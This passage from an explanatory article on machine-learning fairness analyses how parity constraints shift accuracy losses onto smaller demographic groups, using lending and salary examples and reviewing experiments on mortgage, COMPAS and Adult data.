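The density assumption affects the numbers more than the pattern. If twice as many people had scores near the threshold, the lender could move it less, and every loss would halve. If half as many did, the formula would no longer apply, because it would put the minority's threshold below zero. If the groups' densities differ, the ratio of the minority's loss per member to the majority's is ((1 − p)/p)² times the ratio of the minority's density to the majority's. A minority with a 10% share would lose less accuracy per member than the majority only if its density near the threshold were less than 1/81 of the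 majority's. With a 40% share, any density below 4/9 of the majority's would be enough, so the smaller group's disadvantage is much less certain when the groups are close in size.

The assumption that the lender maximises accuracy matters more. In Yang and colleagues' more general objective, unequal costs move the unconstrained threshold away from 1/2 but leave the ratio of the shifts unchanged. With the same gap, shares and density, a lender that approves only applicants with at least an 82% chance of repaying, like the one in Hardt and colleagues' case study, would move its thresholds to 0.55 for the smaller group and 0.85 for the larger. The smaller group's new borrowers would all be more likely than not to repay, so its accuracy would rise by 10 points. The larger group's accuracy would fall by 2 points, and overall accuracy would again fall by 0.8. The smaller group would still account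 for most of the lender's extra cost per member, but that cost would not appear as a loss of accuracy.

### The same pattern in predicted numbers

The pattern also holds for models that predict a quantity, such as a salary. Demographic parity then requires the whole distribution of predictions to be the same in each group. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, worked out which attribute-aware predictions satisfy this with the smallest average squared error, assuming that the unconstrained predictions vary continuously. The method finds a person's rank within their own group, looks up the unconstrained prediction at that rank in every group, and averages the results with population shares as weights:

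fair prediction at rank u = Σ P(S = s) × Q_s(u).

Here Q_s is the quantile function of group s, which gives the prediction at each rank. The resulting average distribution is called a Wasserstein barycenter. It is the common distribution that requires the least total movement of predictions, measured by squared distance and weighted by group size.

Suppose the median predicted salary is $40,000 in a group that makes up 10% of the population and $50,000 in the group that makes up the other 90%. The person at the median of either group gets a fair prediction of 0.1 × 40,000 + 0.9 × 50,000 = $49,000. The prediction rises by $9,000 for the minority member and falls by $1,000 for the majority member.

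The weighting applies to the spread of predictions as well as to the middle. Chzhen and Schreuder work out the case in which each group's predictions are normally distributed. If the standard deviation is $5,000 in the smaller group and $10,000 in the larger, both groups end up with a standard deviation of $9,500. The prediction for a minority member one standard deviation above the group's mean rises from $45,000 to $58,500, and the prediction for one the same distance below rises from $35,000 to $39,500. Each new prediction is close to the unconstrained prediction for a majority member of the same rank.

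Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, extend the analysis to constraints that allow some gap to remain. For two groups and squared error, they show that the best solution leaves the weighted average of the groups' predictions unchanged at each rank. Each group's prediction moves by the reduction in the gap multiplied by the other group's share. If the employer allows a $4,000 gap at each rank, the two medians become $45,400 and $49,400. The minority's prediction moves by $5,400 and the majority's by $600, still a ratio of nine to one.

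The squared errors follow the classification formulas. Under exact parity, the squared change is proportional to (1 − p)² for a minority member and p² for a majority member, and the total squared change across both groups is proportional to p(1 − p). The squared change is therefore 81 times as large for the person at the minority's median as for the person at the majority's median, the same ratio as for the accuracy losses.

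### Total cost and cost per member

As the minority's share p of the population shrinks, the factor p(1 − p) in the overall loss shrinks, but the factor (1 − p)² in the minority's own loss grows. The table uses the same 30-point gap and density of 1 as before. The last column gives the overall loss when outcomes are perfectly predictable and the base rates differ by 30 points. In that case the minority loses 30 points at any share below one half.

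| Minority's population share | Minority loss, uncertain outcomes | Majority loss, uncertain outcomes | Overall loss, uncertain outcomes | Overall loss, predictable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.2 points | 1.4 points | 2.2 points | 12 points |
| 20% | 5.8 points | 0.4 points | 1.4 points | 6 points |
| 10% | 7.3 points | 0.09 points | 0.8 points | 3 points |
| 5% | 8.1 points | 0.02 points | 0.4 points | 1.5 points |
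| 1% | 8.8 points | 0.001 points | 0.09 points | 0.3 points |

When outcomes are uncertain, reducing the minority's share from 40% to 1% cuts the overall accuracy loss by a factor of 24 but almost triples the loss per minority member. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy will therefore see the smallest loss from parity where each member of the smaller group loses the most.

In *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) study decisions with a fixed number of places, where parity means taking a place from someone in one group and giving it to someone in the other. The number of such swaps can't exceed the size of the smaller group, so the limit on the total loss shrinks with that group. When they randomly removed members of the disadvantaged group from the Adult dataset, the model lost less overall precision under demographic parity as the group became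 smaller.

Goethals and colleagues also suggest group size as a possible reason why parity reduced precision only slightly on a law school dataset, despite a large difference in base rates. The average loss there was 0.5 points, compared with 2.5 on the Adult dataset. They conclude that fairness reduces precision little when the smallest group is small enough. That is true for the whole population, but they didn't measure the loss within the smallest group, so their results can't show whether the loss per member rose as the group shrank.

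### When the small group is the advantaged one

These formulas hold whichever group starts with the higher selection rate. A group's size determines how far its threshold moves, and whether its selection rate starts above or below the other group's determines the direction.

In the earlier variation, 80% of the smaller group would repay. If outcomes are perfectly predictable, the best common selection rate is still 50%, which again gives an accuracy of 70% in the smaller group and 97% overall. This is levelling down, because decisions for the 900 don't change, while 30 people who would have repaid lose a loan and nobody gains one.

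With uncertain outcomes and a 30-point gap, the smaller group's threshold would rise from 0.50 to 0.77, while the larger group's would fall only to 0.47. The selection rate would drop by 27 points in the small advantaged group and rise by 3 points in the large disadvantaged one. Lei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a neural network on a sample of COMPAS records in which 20% of the defendants were white. Under a demographic parity penalty, the share of white defendants predicted not to reoffend fell from 74.7% to 49.0%, while the share among all other defendants rose only from 46.0% to 46.3%.

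## Whether other parity criteria shift the loss in the same way

When base rates differ, demographic parity forces even a perfectly informed lender to make mistakes, but equal opportunity, equal false positive rates, equalized odds and equal group accuracy do not. A perfect model approves everyone who would repay and nobody who would default, so every group has the same true positive rate (100%), false positive rate (0%) and accuracy (100%). Hardt and colleagues designed equal opportunity and equalized odds to allow a perfect model, and *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* notes that equal accuracy allows one too. These constraints therefore reduce accuracy only when the model is imperfect. Group size still matters, but differently for each constraint.

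### Equal true positive rates

Suppose the smaller group has the lower true positive rate, and the lender lowers its threshold to satisfy equal opportunity. Approving one more applicant whose probability of repaying, η, is below 1/2 adds 1 − 2η expected mistakes and η expected approvals of people who would repay. How much this raises the group's true positive rate depends on how many of its members would repay. In the opening example, 20 of the 100 people in the smaller group and 450 of the 900 in the larger would repay, so one more approved repayer raises the rate by 5 points in the smaller group and by about 0.2 points in the larger.

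At the optimum, closing a little more of the gap must cost the same number of expected mistakes in either group. Let P(S = s, Y = 1) be the share of all applicants who belong to group s and would repay, here 0.02 and 0.45. The condition then gives

threshold for group s = 1 / (2 ± t / P(S = s, Y = 1)),

with a plus sign for the disadvantaged group and a minus sign for the advantaged one. As before, t is just large enough to bring the gap within the tolerance. Zeng and colleagues proved that the most accurate attribute-aware model has this form, and *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) derives the same formula by a different method.

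If t is 0.02, the smaller group's threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.33 and the larger group's rises from 0.50 to 0.51. With a score density of 1 near the thresholds, the smaller group's true positive rate rises by about 35 points and the larger group's falls by about 1. The smaller group loses 2.8 points of accuracy and the larger group 0.01, so overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. Per member, the smaller group's loss is more than 200 times the larger group's, compared with 81 times under demographic parity with the same group sizes and density.

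The size of the threshold change depends on its direction, which is not the case under demographic parity. If t is 0.01, the smaller group's threshold falls to 0.40 if the group is disadvantaged but rises to 0.67 if it is advantaged. Refusing a likely repayer lowers the true positive rate by more than approving an unlikely repayer raises it, so the lender can close more of the gap with refusals before they reduce accuracy too much.

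### Equal false positive rates

The same reasoning applies to false positive rates, except that the number of people who would default now matters. An extra approval adds 1 − η expected approvals of defaulters, and Zeng and colleagues' result becomes

threshold for group s = 1 − 1 / (2 ± t / P(S = s, Y = 0)).

The plus sign now belongs to the group with the higher false positive rate, whose threshold rises.

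The table compares the three corrections for the lender's groups. The numbers in brackets are the ratio of the smaller group's threshold shift to the larger group's. They are exact for demographic parity and approximately right for the other two when the shifts are small.

| Constraint | Whom the correction counts | Group of 900, 450 would repay | Group of 100, 20 would repay | Group of 100, 80 would repay |
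|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone | 900 | 100 (9 times) | 100 (9 times) |
| Equal opportunity | People who would repay | 450 | 20 (22.5 times) | 80 (5.6 times) |
| Equal false positive rates | People who would default | 450 | 80 (5.6 times) | 20 (22.5 times) |

A small group is therefore most exposed to accuracy loss under equal opportunity when it has few positives, and under equal false positive rates when it has few negatives. Group size alone doesn't determine which threshold moves further. If only 10 of the 900 people in the larger group would repay, compared with 20 of the 100 in the smaller group, equal opportunity would move the larger group's threshold further.

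### Equalized odds

Equalized odds requires groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, and a single threshold for each group usually can't achieve that. Hardt and colleagues use each group's ROC curve to explain why. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and equalized odds requires every group to be at the same point on this plot. If the curves differ, the group with the better curve has to move below it, so the group that is hardest to predict limits the accuracy of the others. The lender can move a group below its curve by choosing at random between two thresholds.

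Suppose the lender can achieve a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in the larger group. It knows less about the smaller group, where its best options are a true positive rate of 60% with a false positive rate of 10%, or 80% with 20%. Because only a fifth of the smaller group would repay, the first option classifies 84% of its members correctly and the second 80%. An unconstrained lender would choose the first.

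Under equalized odds, the lender chooses the second option for both groups, because it classifies 80% of the larger group correctly and the first only 75%. Accuracy falls from 90% to 80% in the larger group, from 84% to 80% in the smaller and from 89.4% to 80% overall. The smaller group's weak scores limit which rates the lender can choose, but its choice among them depends largely on the larger group's base rate.

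In this case the larger group loses more, so the loss is visible in overall accuracy. Overall accuracy can hide the loss when the smaller group is easier to predict. For example, if the true and false positive rates were 95% and 5% in the smaller group and 90% and 10% in the larger, equalized odds would lower the smaller group's accuracy by 5 points and overall accuracy by only half a point.

Lei and colleagues say that their findings about the majority's influence do not apply to equalized odds. In their main theorem, every group's selection rate moves towards the majority's base rate, whereas equalized odds allows selection rates to differ.

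The method used to enforce equalized odds can reduce accuracy further. Hardt and colleagues proved that a lender who knows each applicant's true probability of repaying can build the best equalized-odds model by adjusting the decisions those probabilities lead to. But real models only estimate those probabilities. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) cites a 2017 analysis by Woodworth and colleagues, which found that adjusting a trained model can fall short of the best accuracy possible under equalized odds.

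### Equal error rates with unequal accuracy

Hardt and colleagues write that equalized odds makes accuracy equally high in every group, but this isn't always true when base rates differ. If b is a group's base rate, its accuracy is

b × (true positive rate) + (1 − b) × (1 − false positive rate).

Under equalized odds, two groups with base rates b₀ and b₁ therefore differ in accuracy by

(b₀ − b₁) × (true positive rate + false positive rate − 1).

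*Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) illustrates the difference with a constructed example. The task is to detect which demographic groups a social media post is about. Of 200 posts, 100 are about Group A and 20 are about Group B. The table shows the example's two models.

| | Equalized odds, Group A | Equalized odds, Group B | Equal accuracy, Group A | Equal accuracy, Group B |
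|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 16 | 77 | 15 |
| Missed | 20 | 4 | 23 | 5 |
| Wrongly flagged | 30 | 54 | 23 | 41 |
| Correctly left unflagged | 70 | 126 | 77 | 139 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 30% | 23% | 23% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 71% | 77% | 77% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that equalized odds can disadvantage a "statistical minority", and that the extra false alarms could mislead any toxicity detector trained on these labels. Here "minority" means a group that fewer posts are about. Both accuracy figures are based on the same 200 posts, so the example concerns base rates and doesn't show the effect of a group's population share.

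The two models also differ in more than their fairness criterion. The second has a lower false positive rate for both groups, and it nearly satisfies equalized odds as well. Much of Group B's improvement comes from this lower false positive rate.

Under equalized odds, the group with the lower base rate has lower accuracy only if the false positive rate exceeds the false negative rate, the fraction of positives that the model misses. If the true positive rate were 70% and the false positive rate 20% for both groups, accuracy would be 75% for Group A and 79% for Group B, which has the lower base rate.

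Gupta and colleagues also state a theorem that equalized odds and equal accuracy are compatible only if base rates are equal or the model guesses at random. As stated, the theorem is too strong, because the two are also compatible when the true positive and false positive rates add up to 100%. This is true of a perfect model and of the lender's baseline, whose rates are 90% and 10% in both groups.

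### Equal group accuracy

If a constraint requires exactly equal accuracy in both groups, overall accuracy equals each group's accuracy, whatever their population shares. A small group's accuracy therefore can't be lower than the overall figure. But the constraint allows accuracy to fall in both groups. A model that classifies 60% of each group correctly satisfies it, even if the baseline classified 90% of one group and 75% of the other correctly.

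The common accuracy can't exceed the best achievable for the harder-to-predict group. If the best attribute-aware model is correct for 90% of the larger group and 75% of the smaller, the lender can equalise the two accuracies only by making worse decisions for the larger group. Overall accuracy would fall from 88.5% to at most 75%, and the smaller group would gain nothing. If the smaller group were easier to predict, its accuracy would fall instead, and overall accuracy would barely change.

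Requiring equal accuracy can help the less accurate group only if the baseline model isn't already the best possible for that group. Gupta and colleagues trained a neural network to detect seven racial groups in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus of 135,556 posts. Without a fairness penalty, its accuracy was 86.9% for Black people, the group with the most posts, and 65.0% for Native Americans, who had about a tenth as many. With a penalty on accuracy differences, accuracy was 83.9% for Black people and 79.0% for Native Americans. It rose for five of the seven groups and fell for the two that had started highest.

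These figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Equalized odds would equalise both rates, and therefore balanced accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that equal accuracy is the better criterion. Zeng and colleagues' "overall accuracy equality" also uses the two rates without weighting them by base rate, so it isn't equal group accuracy in the sense used here.

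### When the population's mix changes

The training data may contain a smaller share of minority members than the population the model will serve. Maity, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, worked out when a constraint they call risk parity helps in that case. Risk parity requires equal average loss across groups, which means equal group accuracy if the loss counts mistakes. They assume that each model's error rate within a group is the same in both populations, so only the groups' shares differ.

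Suppose the baseline's error rate is R₁ in the majority and a higher R₀ in the minority, and risk parity gives both groups an error rate of r. The constraint then lowers overall accuracy, or leaves it unchanged, if the majority's share of the new population is at least

(R₀ − r) / (R₀ − R₁).

When equalizing error rates makes predictions less accurate for the majority and more accurate for the minority, it lowers overall accuracy only if the majority's share of the population is above a cut-off. Suppose the baseline's error rates are 10% for the majority and 30% for the minority, and the constraint brings both to 14%. The cut-off is then a majority share of 80%. In a population that is 90% majority, the constraint raises the overall error from 12% to 14%, but in a balanced population it lowers the error from 20% to 14%. The minority gains 16 points of accuracy in both cases, and only the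 groups' weights in the average change. If the common error rate were 32%, the constraint would hurt both groups and lower overall accuracy at any mix.

Maity and colleagues also tested equalized odds in a simulation with two equally common labels, reducing the smaller group's share of the training data to as little as 2%. At that share, a model with only a loose constraint misclassified all of the group's negative cases, and its accuracy on a balanced population was close to 75%. A tight constraint kept accuracy on the balanced population nearly constant, whatever the group's share of the training data.

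The effect was smaller on COMPAS, where Maity and colleagues defined four groups by sex and race. Over 100 runs, the tightly constrained model averaged 65.2% accuracy on test data with equal numbers from each group, and the loosely constrained model averaged 63.4%. On test data with the original mix of groups, the tightly constrained model averaged 66.0% and the loosely constrained one 66.8%. This suggests that equalized odds shifted accuracy from the larger groups to the smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern under demographic parity, but they do not report accuracy for each group.

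### Who gains and who loses approval

A constraint can improve a group's access to loans and still make decisions about its members less accurate. Yang and colleagues analyse demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates. Their theorems cover selection rates, true and false positive rates, and precision (the share of approved people who would repay), but not accuracy.

An attribute-aware constraint can only lower the disadvantaged group's threshold and raise the advantaged group's. The disadvantaged group's selection, true positive and false positive rates therefore can't fall. Its precision can't rise, because newly approved applicants are less likely to repay than those already approved. For the advantaged group, the three rates can't rise and precision can't fall.

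The effect on accuracy depends on how the lender weighs its mistakes. If both kinds of mistake count equally, moving the thresholds away from 1/2 can't make decisions more accurate for either group, even the one that gains loans. If making a bad loan costs the lender more than refusing a good one, the disadvantaged group's accuracy can rise, as it did for the lender with the 82% threshold.

The effects of a fairness constraint are less predictable when the model can't use group membership, because it then can't apply different thresholds to the groups. Suppose the lender sees only three applicant profiles and wants to satisfy demographic parity.

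| Profile | In the group of 900 | In the group of 100 | Share who would repay, groups combined | Unconstrained baseline | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 270 | 30 | 90% | Approve | Approve |
| Borderline | 270 | 10 | 55% | Approve | Refuse |
| Weak | 360 | 60 | 10% | Refuse | Refuse |

The baseline approves 60% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group. The constrained model approves 30% of each, so both groups receive fewer loans.

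1. The lender works out which group each profile resembles. The borderline profile describes 30% of the larger group but only 10% of the smaller, so it is "advantaged-like". The weak profile describes 40% and 60%, so it is "disadvantaged-like". The strong profile is equally common in both groups and therefore neutral.
2. The constraint raises the threshold for the advantaged-like profile and lowers it for the disadvantaged-like one.
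3. The lender makes the cheapest changes first. Refusing all 280 borderline applicants closes the gap and adds 28 expected mistakes. Approving all 420 weak applicants would also close it, but would add 336.
4. The 280 refused applicants include 10 from the smaller group, who are the masked candidates in this example.

Yang and colleagues give a general condition for this outcome, based on how far each profile's repayment probability is from the threshold and how strongly the profile indicates group membership. If removing approvals from advantaged-like profiles always comes before adding them to disadvantaged-like ones, neither group's targeted rate can rise, and if the order is reversed, neither can fall. When neither condition holds, the constraint may remove some approvals and add others, and whether a group's rate rises or falls can depend on the tolerance. A loose constraint might lower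 the rate below the baseline while a strict one raises it above.

The same change in selection rates can raise or lower a group's accuracy. In the example, 154 of the 280 borderline applicants would repay. If 9 of the 10 masked candidates are among them, refusing everyone with this profile lowers the smaller group's accuracy by 8 points and the larger group's by 2.2. If only 2 of the 10 would repay, the smaller group's accuracy rises by 6 points and the larger group's falls by 3.8. Overall accuracy falls by 2.8 points in both cases.

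## What experiments found when they reported accuracy by group

A change in selection rates can raise or lower a group's accuracy, so an experiment has to measure accuracy separately for each group to show which groups lost accuracy, but few do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, reviewed earlier comparisons of fairness methods on tabular data, such as loan and census records, and found that most focused on overall performance. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, similarly complain that most papers proposing new methods report overall accuracy and a parity gap. So when a paper reports that a fairness constraint barely lowers overall accuracy, it usually omits the figures that would show whether a small group lost much more.

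### Mortgage applications

Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2023) do give these figures for US mortgages in *AI and Housing Discrimination*, using 2.9 million applications that lenders disclosed for 2019 under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. They trained a model to reproduce the lenders' decisions, then retrained it under demographic parity with exponentiated gradient, a method that reweights and relabels the training data to bring the groups' selection rates closer. They compared Black applicants with everyone else, including people whose race was not recorded. The table gives their results for a fifth of the applications.

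| | Black applicants | Other applicants | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 44,018 | 528,308 | 572,326 |
| Accuracy, unconstrained baseline | 92.6% | 86.8% | 87.2% |
| Accuracy, constrained model | 77.9% | 84.9% | 84.4% |
| Loss of accuracy | 14.7 points | 1.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Selection rate, unconstrained baseline | 10.7% | 28.1% | 26.8% |
| Selection rate, constrained model | 28.4% | 29.8% | 29.7% |
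| Lenders' actual approval rate | 17.9% | 39.7% | 38.0% |

The overall loss is the average of the two groups' losses, weighted by group size: 0.923 × 1.83 + 0.077 × 14.71 = 2.82 points. Black applicants are 7.7% of the total but account for 40% of that loss. If accuracy for everyone else had stayed the same, the same overall drop would have meant a loss of 37 points for Black applicants. That is the upper limit d/p, and it is far above the 14.71 points they lost.

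The published totals also imply that the mistakes the constrained model added were approvals of Black applicants whom lenders had refused. It made about 7,200 of these, compared with about 40 for the baseline. It also refused about 2,600 Black applicants whom lenders had approved, down from about 3,200. In total, it approved 7,772 more Black applicants than the baseline did, but only about 650 more of those whom lenders had approved. "Accuracy" here means agreement with lenders who, according to Zou and Khern-am-nuai, approved Black applicants less often than similar applicants of other races.

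The higher selection rate under parity accounts for only 3 of the 14.7 points of lost accuracy. A model that approves 28.4% of a group in which lenders approved 17.9% must disagree with the lenders about at least 10.4% of the group, and the baseline already disagreed about 7.4%. The rest of the loss reflects how poorly the constrained model identified the Black applicants whom lenders had approved.

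The other applicants' results also suggest that a more accurate model could have met the constraint. Their selection rate rose by 1.7 points, although the most accurate attribute-aware model would have lowered it slightly. Among them, the model made about 9,400 more wrong approvals and about 300 fewer correct ones. If scores are equally dense near the threshold in both groups, the formula for uncertain outcomes predicts a loss per member 144 times as large for a group with a 7.7% share as for the rest, but the actual ratio was 8.

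In the study, accuracy fell sharply for a small group but only modestly overall. The study can't show how much of the group's loss was due to its size, because Black applicants also had a much lower approval rate in the data and the study did not vary their share of the applicants.

### Samples with a fixed minority share

Lei and colleagues did control group size, sampling from three datasets so that one group always made up 80% of the records and the other 20%. In the COMPAS sample already described, the smaller group was white defendants, and the model predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In Adult, the smaller group was women, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The COMPAS sample had 2,500 training records and 750 test records, and the Adult sample had 15,000 and 5,000.

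The researchers trained neural networks and logistic regression models, first without a constraint and then with a penalty for violating demographic parity. They reported each group's negative prediction rate, which is 100% minus its selection rate.

| Dataset and model | Overall accuracy | Negative predictions, group of 20% | Negative predictions, group of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | 68.0% → 66.8% | 74.7% → 49.0% | 46.0% → 46.3% |
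| COMPAS, logistic regression | 67.5% → 66.4% | 74.5% → 50.2% | 47.0% → 48.1% |
| Adult, neural network | 85.1% → 83.2% | 92.3% → 77.3% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| Adult, logistic regression | 82.0% → 80.6% | 88.1% → 69.8% | 67.5% → 67.9% |

In every row, the smaller group's rate moved by at least 15 points and the larger group's by about 1 point or less, as we would expect from the theorem about majorities. This happened with both kinds of model. The smaller group received more positive predictions each time, but a positive prediction is unfavorable in COMPAS and favorable in Adult.

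These experiments don't report accuracy for each group, so any figure for the smaller group's loss is an inference. If the larger group's accuracy stayed the same, the neural networks' drops in overall accuracy imply losses of 6 points for white defendants and 9.5 points for women. The larger group's steady selection rate makes that assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

A 6-point loss in accuracy would also be much smaller than the change in predictions for white defendants. About 26 more of every 100 white defendants were predicted to reoffend. If no predictions changed from reoffending to not reoffending, a 6-point loss would mean that about 16 of those 26 predictions went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right.

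The third dataset was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The model predicted whether each person was male or female, and the sensitive attribute was whether the person had blond hair. Blond people made up 80% of the sample. Without a constraint, the model classified 57.3% of the people without blond hair as female. Under demographic parity, it classified 98.8% of them as female, so it must have misclassified nearly all the men in that group.

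Lei and colleagues say that overall accuracy stayed almost the same, which is hard to reconcile with such a large change. If the baseline correctly classified 95% of the people without blond hair, roughly the accuracy their models reached in a related experiment, then at most 62% of the group could have been women, and the constrained model was wrong about at least 36%. The group's accuracy would have fallen by at least 31 points, enough to lower overall accuracy by 6 points unless the model improved on blond people. Either the baseline was much less accurate for this group or overall accuracy fell more than they describe.

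### One model shared by four data holders

Lei and colleagues came closer to measuring group accuracy in a test of federated learning, in which several data holders, called clients, train one shared model without pooling their records. They divided part of the Adult dataset among four clients with 3,000 training records each. They report that women made up 80% of the first client's records and 20% of each of the others', which works out to 35% across all four clients.

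| | Accuracy, client 1 | Accuracy, clients 2–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model, no constraint | 82.5% | 90.3% |
| Shared model, demographic parity | 74.8% | 89.9% |
| Client's own model, no constraint | 81.6% | 89.0% |
| Client's own model, demographic parity | 79.0% | 88.2% |

Under the constraint, the shared model lost 7.7 points of accuracy at the first client and 0.4 points at the others. When the first client trained its own model with the same penalty, that model lost only 2.6 points. Both models were tested on this client's data, but the client's main group made up 80% of the training data for its own model and 35% for the shared one. The shared model also had four times as much training data, which should have helped. This comparison is the most direct evidence in these experiments that a group's share of the training data affects how much accuracy it loses.

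The first client gained 0.9 points by joining the shared model when there was no constraint, but lost 4.2 points by joining when there was one. A client with an unusual population might therefore prefer not to take part.

We can estimate each group's accuracy from the client figures if we assume that the shared model was equally accurate for a given group at every client. By this estimate, accuracy fell from about 80% to 70% for the network's smaller group and rose from about 93% to 95% for its larger group. Average accuracy over the four clients fell by only 2.2 points.

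Given these estimates, the description probably reverses the sexes, in which case men were the smaller group and lost the 10 points. The Adult model in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* was much less accurate for men than for women, so the baseline figures fit a network with fewer men. The earlier sample with 80% men also gave baseline accuracies of 82.0% and 85.1%, close to the first client's 82.5% and well below the others' 90.3%. The effect of group size would be the same whichever sex was the smaller group.

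A similar test on CelebA gave a less clear result. The fairness constraint lowered the shared model's accuracy from 94.8% to 65.6% at the minority client and from 94.3% to 88.8% at the others. But when the minority client trained its own model, the constraint still lowered its accuracy from 91.8% to 69.7%. The client lost 22 points on its own and 29 in the network, so its minority position can explain only part of the loss.

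### A large loss in a group that was not small

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, found a large and unequal accuracy loss in COMPAS data, even though neither of the groups they compared was small. They trained a series of models with different trade-offs between accuracy and demographic parity, then compared the most accurate model with the one that had the smallest parity gap. They report accuracy losses of 30.93% for Black people and 4.51% for everyone else.

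Those figures are percentages of the baseline accuracy. Accuracy fell by 23.5 points for Black people, from 76.0% to 52.5%, and by 3.7 points for others, from 81.9% to 78.2%. Black people made up 44.5% of the records, so these figures imply an overall loss of about 12.5 points, which would have been noticeable even without a breakdown by group.

These accuracies measure how often the model agreed with the risk category that the COMPAS software had assigned, because the main dataset doesn't record who reoffended. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also used follow-up records to compare the predictions with recorded reoffending over two years. The table gives rates calculated from their counts for 621 Black people and 623 others.

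| | Black people | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against recorded reoffending, baseline | 72.6% | 75.8% |
| Accuracy against recorded reoffending, parity model | 59.4% | 72.4% |
| Rated low risk, baseline | 64.9% | 86.8% |
| Rated low risk, parity model | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| No recorded reoffence | 57.8% | 71.3% |

The parity model rated almost everybody low risk. Its accuracy in each group was therefore close to the fraction of that group with no recorded reoffence, which was lower for Black people. A model like this would have the same accuracy for Black people whether they made up 5% or 95% of the population, so group size can't explain the difference in accuracy between groups.

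The result also doesn't show how much accuracy had to be lost to achieve parity. The baseline rated 65% of Black people and 87% of others low risk, and a model could have met the constraint at a common rate between those two. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai instead chose the model with the smallest gap, which exceeded both rates and added errors in both groups. They argue that such losses don't really harm society because arrest records are racially biased, but the model's near-uniform predictions would be a problem even with unbiased labels.

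Their results for Hispanic people don't test a smaller group either. Accuracy reportedly fell by 22.08% for Hispanic people and 4.09% for others, or 17.1 and 3.3 percentage points. But in the follow-up counts, 731 of the 1,244 people are in the Hispanic group, 110 more than in the Black group. Another set of accuracies in the appendix also implies a share of about 58%. The group labelled Hispanic therefore probably also includes Black people.

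Under equalized odds, which group lost more accuracy depended on the label. Measured against the COMPAS risk category, accuracy fell by 4.5 points for Black people and rose by 1.3 points for others. Measured against recorded reoffending, it fell by 0.3 points for Black people and 1.0 point for others, changes that amount to only a few people in each group. The loss for Black people was far smaller under equalized odds than under the other constraint, although Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe the two constraints' results as equivalent.

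The two COMPAS experiments also differ in whose predictions changed most. In Lei and colleagues' sample, where white defendants were the smaller group, predictions for white defendants changed while those for the other group stayed almost the same. In Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's data, where the groups were nearly equal in size, predictions changed for both groups, but more for Black defendants. The experiments also used different training methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of group size. It does show that the racial group whose predictions change most can differ even when the data come from the same source.

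### Selection rates and true positive rates on tabular data

Chen and colleagues ran a much broader comparison of eight fairness methods on five datasets, which covered income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare needs. They combined the datasets with different sensitive attributes and four kinds of model to create 44 tasks, and ran each method 20 times on each task. They call the groups privileged and unprivileged, and the baseline models generally gave the unprivileged group fewer favourable predictions.

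Comparing each of the eight methods with an unconstrained model on the 32 tasks with a single sensitive attribute gave 256 results. The table shows how many of them were statistically significant changes.

| | Rose | No significant change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, unprivileged group | 164 | 84 | 8 |
| Selection rate, privileged group | 19 | 104 | 133 |
| True positive rate, unprivileged group | 142 | 103 | 11 |
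| True positive rate, privileged group | 19 | 107 | 130 |
| False positive rate, unprivileged group | 156 | 93 | 7 |
| False positive rate, privileged group | 17 | 122 | 117 |

The direction of this trade-off is clear, but Chen and colleagues overstate it by calling it zero-sum, meaning that one group's gain is the other's loss. In almost half of the comparisons, the privileged group's selection rate did not fall significantly. The average changes were also unequal. FairSMOTE, a method that adds synthetic records to balance the training data, raised the unprivileged group's selection rate by 4.9 points and lowered the privileged group's by 2.6.

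Tasks that combined two attributes, such as sex and race, showed a similar pattern. The selection rate of the least privileged of four groups rose in 57 of 84 comparisons and fell in 4. The most privileged group's rate rose in 15 and fell in 41.

None of this shows which group lost accuracy, because Chen and colleagues report accuracy only for the whole population. When the true and false positive rates both rise, the net effect on accuracy depends on the base rate. Reweighting, a method that gives some training records more influence than others, raised the unprivileged group's true positive rate by an average of 5.5 points and its false positive rate by 3.8. For a group with a base rate of 30%, those changes would lower accuracy by

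0.7 × 3.8 − 0.3 × 5.5 = 1.0 point.

The privileged group's two rates fell by 5.8 and 4.3 points, which at the same base rate would raise its accuracy by 1.3 points, while the group that gained favourable predictions would lose accuracy. Both effects would reverse at base rates above about 43%. These figures are averages over many tasks, so they illustrate the problem but don't estimate the result for any one dataset.

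### Changing predictions for only one group

Chen and colleagues then looked for a way to help the unprivileged group without harming the privileged one. They modified MirrorFair, which trains one model on the original data and another on an altered copy, then combines their predictions. Their version applied MirrorFair only to the unprivileged group and kept the baseline predictions for everyone else.

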